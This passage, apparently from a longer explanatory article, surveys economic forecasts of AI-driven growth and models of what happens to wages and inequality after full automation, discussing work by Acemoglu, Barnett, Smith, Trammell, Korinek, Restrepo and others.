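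Potlogea and Ho concluded from this that economists who are nearly certain AI won't cause explosive growth are overconfident, as are people who are nearly certain it will. The test shows that GATE's results don't depend on eager investors or on workers who switch jobs easily. But in all of these runs AI eventually becomes able to do every task, which many skeptics doubt. Potlogea and Ho also worried that adding more and more obstacles would amount to forcing the model to produce a particular answer.

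### Other forecasts and the economy of 2026

Acemoglu reaches his much lower forecast with a simpler calculation. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14 percent, which gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the whole decade. Even allowing for extra investment, he forecasts that American output will rise by less than 2 percent in total.

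The number of tasks explains only part of the difference between Acemoglu's forecast and GATE's. Under GATE's default formulas, if AI took over the same 4.6 percent of tasks, output would rise by about 8 percent, provided that the supply of digital workers for those tasks was unlimited and displaced workers moved to other work. Acemoglu assumes that AI makes existing work moderately cheaper, while GATE allows it to supply vastly more of that work. His low forecast is therefore reasonable for AI that mainly cuts costs, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if AI could do most jobs.

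Korinek, Jones and colleagues published a set of scenarios for 2030 in September 2026. In the mildest one, AI's effect on growth is much closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to GATE's default run. Displaced workers in these scenarios have to search for new jobs, an assumption that falls between GATE's two extremes.

GATE's predictions for the early years already look wrong. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1 percent in 2026. Growth would have to increase about sevenfold within a year to reach GATE's figure for 2027. Investment is also far below the simulated level. Potlogea and Ho put the planner's optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, while the model's builders estimated actual spending on computing at about $200 billion in 2024. Adding investor doubt and the gap between private and social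 benefits to the model lowers the planner's share only to about 15 percent.

Spending is nevertheless rising quickly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If Anthropic kept up that pace for four more years, it alone would be spending about $10 trillion a year, close to a tenth of current world output. No company could finance that without enormous revenue from AI in the meantime.

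Potlogea and Ho see the gap between simulated and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they add that the harms AI might cause count against investing more. The world's workers are paid about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward could justify huge spending. But this reasoning applies to investors only if they expect full automation and expect to keep a good part of the gains. They may doubt both, or expect governments to regulate AI or tax its profits. Potlogea and Ho accept that investors may also see important flaws in the model, and they could not identify the main reason for the gap.

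## Comparative advantage and wages after full automation

GATE doesn't model wages, so forecasts of what people would earn after full automation come from simpler models and from arguments about comparative advantage. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) accepts that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work even if machines were better at everything, and that they would gain from trading with machines. He denies only that these gains guarantee a wage a person can live on. People often summarize his view incorrectly as the claim that comparative advantage would vanish.

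### The price of an hour of AI

Suppose that in an hour an AI system, with robots for the physical work, can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals, while a person can write 1 report or cook 10 meals. The AI gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. But the AI can cook ten meals in six minutes, and no customer would pay more for an hour of the person's work than for those six minutes. The person can therefore earn at most 5 cents an hour if an hour of AI costs 50 cents, or at most $50 if it costs $500.

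Her comparative advantage is the same at both prices, so we can't infer from it what she will earn. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) thinks the price of AI could stay high. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. He reposted the essay in 2026 with some clarifications.

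Smith's main reason is that computing power will always be limited, and people don't need any of it to work. He imagines an amount of compute that could produce $1,000 of value an hour in medicine or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI is five times as productive in medicine, but using it there would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human doctor keeps her job.

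The outcome changes if compute gets cheaper. Replacing the human doctor takes a fifth of that compute, which costs $400 when the full amount earns $2,000 in engineering. If AI engineers became so common that the price of the full amount fell to $900, replacing her would cost $180, less than the $200 her hour is worth. She would then have to take a pay cut or lose the work.

Smith replies that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. That may happen, but it would require valuable new uses to appear at least as fast as new chips. This is a prediction about demand and doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

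Smith also discusses an exception. Horses were still relatively good at pulling things after cars arrived, but they needed urban land and human care that had become more valuable for other uses, and their numbers fell steeply. People and AI both need energy. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks the difficulty of making chips may limit AI before energy does, and that governments would probably step in if it didn't. In the repost he favors laws to stop data centers from taking too much energy and land. He and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest, since both expect trouble if AI competes with people for something scarce.

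### Barnett's argument for very low wages

Barnett treats each AI worker as an addition to the labor supply. If software can do any job, companies can add workers as fast as they can make chips and robots. Each extra worker then adds less to output than the last, unless factories, roads and other capital grow as well. Barnett thinks this other capital could lag at first, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would take enormous planning and many slow permits.

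Factories and roads could catch up later, partly because AI would help build them. But investment can't expand what Barnett considers the most basic inputs, such as land and energy. Before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew faster than farming improved, and wages stayed near subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. Faster innovation ended that, and Barnett thinks innovation by AI could keep wages high for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

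His last premise explains how wages could stay below subsistence. When people are the only workers, wages that low cause deaths, which make labor scarcer until pay recovers. AI workers need energy but no food, and if they can do a person's work for less than it costs that person to live, companies can keep adding them even after human wages have fallen below subsistence.

Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These are personal guesses, which he lowered because regulations might protect human workers, customers might prefer them, and many people would hesitate to trust AI with management and government.

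A formula of the kind he uses gives a sense of the sizes involved:

Y = A · L^0.6 · K^0.35 · W^0.05

Here L is people and AI workers together, K is capital such as factories, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents are the shares of income that go to labor, capital and land, and their values are roughly realistic for today's economy.

If AI multiplies labor by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 94 percent, from $30 an hour to less than $2. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only 29 percent, to about $21. Technology would have to improve by 41 percent to make up for that loss, which would take about 35 years at 1 percent a year. The risk to wages in the next few decades therefore comes mainly from capital growing more slowly than labor, and it would shrink if AI helped build factories fast enough.

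Scarce land lowers wages very slowly in this formula. Without technical progress, labor and capital would both have to grow by a factor of 10^20 to cut wages by 90 percent, which would take a century of growth at about 58 percent a year. But the formula fixes land's share of income at 5 percent. Trammell and Korinek note that if land is a gross complement to other inputs, its share eventually approaches 100 percent and land holds back all growth. They think this limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, because natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income and that share is not noticeably rising. Barnett's forecast for the next century is hard to reach through land alone unless land becomes much more important than it is now.

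Critics of the essay asked why Barnett counts AI as labor. They argued that companies buy chips and software as they buy other machines, and that in his formula more capital raises wages. Pay rose even as power looms replaced weavers and trains replaced wagon drivers. But looms and trains still needed people to run them. The effect on wages depends on whether machines still need people, not on whether the formula counts AI as labor or capital. Trammell and Korinek count robots as capital and still find that adding more of them stops raising wages once they are perfect substitutes for people.

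The critics also thought it made no sense to worry about wages in a civilization that had reached the limits of physics, because its technology would meet every need. This objection is about living standards, and Barnett is broadly optimistic about those for reasons unrelated to wages.

### How wages can rise while the labor share disappears

If machines can build more machines, the income of machine owners keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. Trammell and Korinek found one exception, in which machines build machines but consumer goods still require people. They set it aside because it depends on a very specific production function for those goods.

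Wages depend on how closely machines resemble people. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once investors have built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, both groups gain from trade and existing workers' total pay rises, although those who compete most directly with the newcomers may earn less.

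A made-up economy with one unit of labor shows how widely the results can differ. When machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, output is (√M + √L)², where M is the number of machines and L is labor. When they are perfect substitutes, output is M + L. The last column adds a fixed amount of land that receives 5 percent of income.

| Machines | Wage, imperfect substitutes | Wage, perfect substitutes | Wage, perfect substitutes and fixed land |
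|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1 | 0.60 |

With 10,000 machines, workers receive 1 percent of income or less in every column, but the highest wage is almost 170 times the lowest. The columns show the three patterns Trammell and Korinek find when new technology improves only machines, in which wages rise, stagnate, or fall toward zero.

If land is fixed and machines are imperfect substitutes for human labor, wages can rise or fall. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution is above 20 when land's share is 5 percent, so machines would have to be very close substitutes. Trammell also notes in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that a larger economy allows more specialization, which works against the effect of scarce land.

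Wages can fall even when land is plentiful, because investors may move capital away from human workers. For example, a clothing company can buy fully robotic factories or sewing machines for human tailors. When robots improve, the robotic factories earn more, so the company buys fewer sewing machines until both investments pay equally well. Each tailor then has less equipment, produces less and earns less.

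In Trammell and Korinek's version of this example, the size of the effect depends on the share of income from human workshops that goes to equipment. If that share is one third, robots that become four times as efficient reduce each worker's equipment by seven eighths and cut the wage in half. Trammell and Korinek call technology that lowers wages in this way "labor-depleting." At that share, wages rise only if the technology that helps human workers improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

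### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, the Yale economist who developed the task-based approach with Acemoglu, also advises Anthropic on economics. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Wages then approach a simple limit:

wage = compute needed to replace the worker × output from one more unit of compute

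A person who cooks ten meals saves six minutes of AI time, which the economy can use for something else. Her pay equals the value of those six minutes, which is above zero because compute is never free.

Under comparative advantage, AI might at first write all the reports and leave cooking to people. As chips multiplied, the number of reports would grow while the number of meals stayed the same. If the economy needed both in order to keep growing, meals would become so expensive that AI would start cooking too, and the cost of AI would then set the price of a meal. Restrepo calls such work "bottleneck" work, and his examples include producing food and energy, transport and science. Growth doesn't depend on "supplementary" work, which might include crafts or hospitality. People might keep doing that work indefinitely, but they couldn't earn more than it would cost to replace them.

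Restrepo's result casts doubt on Trammell and Korinek's most favorable case. Machines and people might be imperfect substitutes across the whole economy today, but if a fixed amount of compute can do each task, they eventually become perfect substitutes. Wages can keep rising with the number of machines only if machines can't fully replace some human work at any price, for example because customers insist on a person.

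Restrepo's model also conflicts with Smith's view of the price of compute. If technology is otherwise unchanged, the output from an extra unit of compute settles at a constant level, and so do wages. In a second version, AI also does research, so each unit of compute produces more and more, and wages rise too under Restrepo's formula. The labor share still goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second and that total computing power could eventually reach 10^54, which would make ten billion brains a negligible part of the total.

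Restrepo nevertheless proves that average pay never falls below its level before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything as they had before, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy already maximizes output, so moving them couldn't increase it. They must therefore produce, and earn, at least as much outside the zone.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the earlier economy in the proof has no compute. Workers today already use a lot of compute, and wages could rise far above Restrepo's minimum during partial automation and then fall back. In the hypothetical economy used earlier to explain task-based models, the wage peaked at about 30 and fell to 1 under full automation. That fall is consistent with the guarantee, because one worker with no machines would also have earned 1.

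The result also applies only to total wages, so individual workers can still earn less. If a shortage of compute delays automation, Restrepo finds that total wages rise gradually. If companies have plenty of compute but are waiting for better algorithms, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with her skills could do.

Restrepo and Barnett differ mainly because Restrepo assumes people and compute are the only scarce resources. Workers in a zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument about wages fails in that case, though he expects AI to expand the supply of such resources. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. Landowners would gain more than workers lost, but that wouldn't help workers who own no land. Clothing workers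 who depend on rented sewing machines would face a similar problem if investors preferred robots.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions whether automation would be complete. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some skills people use effortlessly, such as handling objects, are harder for machines than logic or mathematics. If machines can never do some essential physical work, the labor share can stay above zero permanently. In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and workers receive half of all income in between. The dates come from very rough estimates of computing costs, but they illustrate how long full automation could lag behind human-level AI.

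### Living on other income

Nine months after his essay on wages, Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize argued in *Life after work* that most people would do well even if wages collapsed, because people also receive income from investments, property and the state (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compared humanity's future to that of Qatari citizens, who make up about 6 percent of their country's workforce and receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. After full automation, AI workers would fill the role that migrants fill in Qatar. They calculated that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

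Barnett and colleagues support this with the history of child labor, which declined as machines made families rich enough to do without their children's wages. They also note that public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10 percent of output a century ago to between 15 and 35 percent. They admit that people who own almost nothing might "perhaps even starve", but consider this unlikely in rich democracies. Wealthy people have so far failed to stop progressive taxation, and Barnett and colleagues expect this to continue.

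That record comes from economies that needed workers. Nobody knows whether voters without economic power could defend the same programs against owners who no longer needed their labor. In his earlier essay, Barnett was more cautious and did not rule out people eventually losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

Private savings would also protect fewer people than the optimistic argument suggests. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022. Trammell and Patel also disagree with Besiroglu, who had told Patel that houses would gain enormously from automation. They argue that an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy, and that the land under it may be worth little. They calculate that the price of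 a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Trammell and Patel also expect the wealth gap between owners of capital to widen. Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income and can invest in private companies that small savers can't. The share of American corporate capital in private companies has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. In the past, accumulating capital raised wages and lowered the return on further capital, which limited inequality. Full automation would remove that limit, and they conclude that only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became unusually generous.

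A worldwide tax matters most for poor countries. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average than rich ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. Once machines can run without those workers, this source of growth disappears, and each country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. The welfare programs in *Life after work* are national, so a country that owned little capital would have little to tax.
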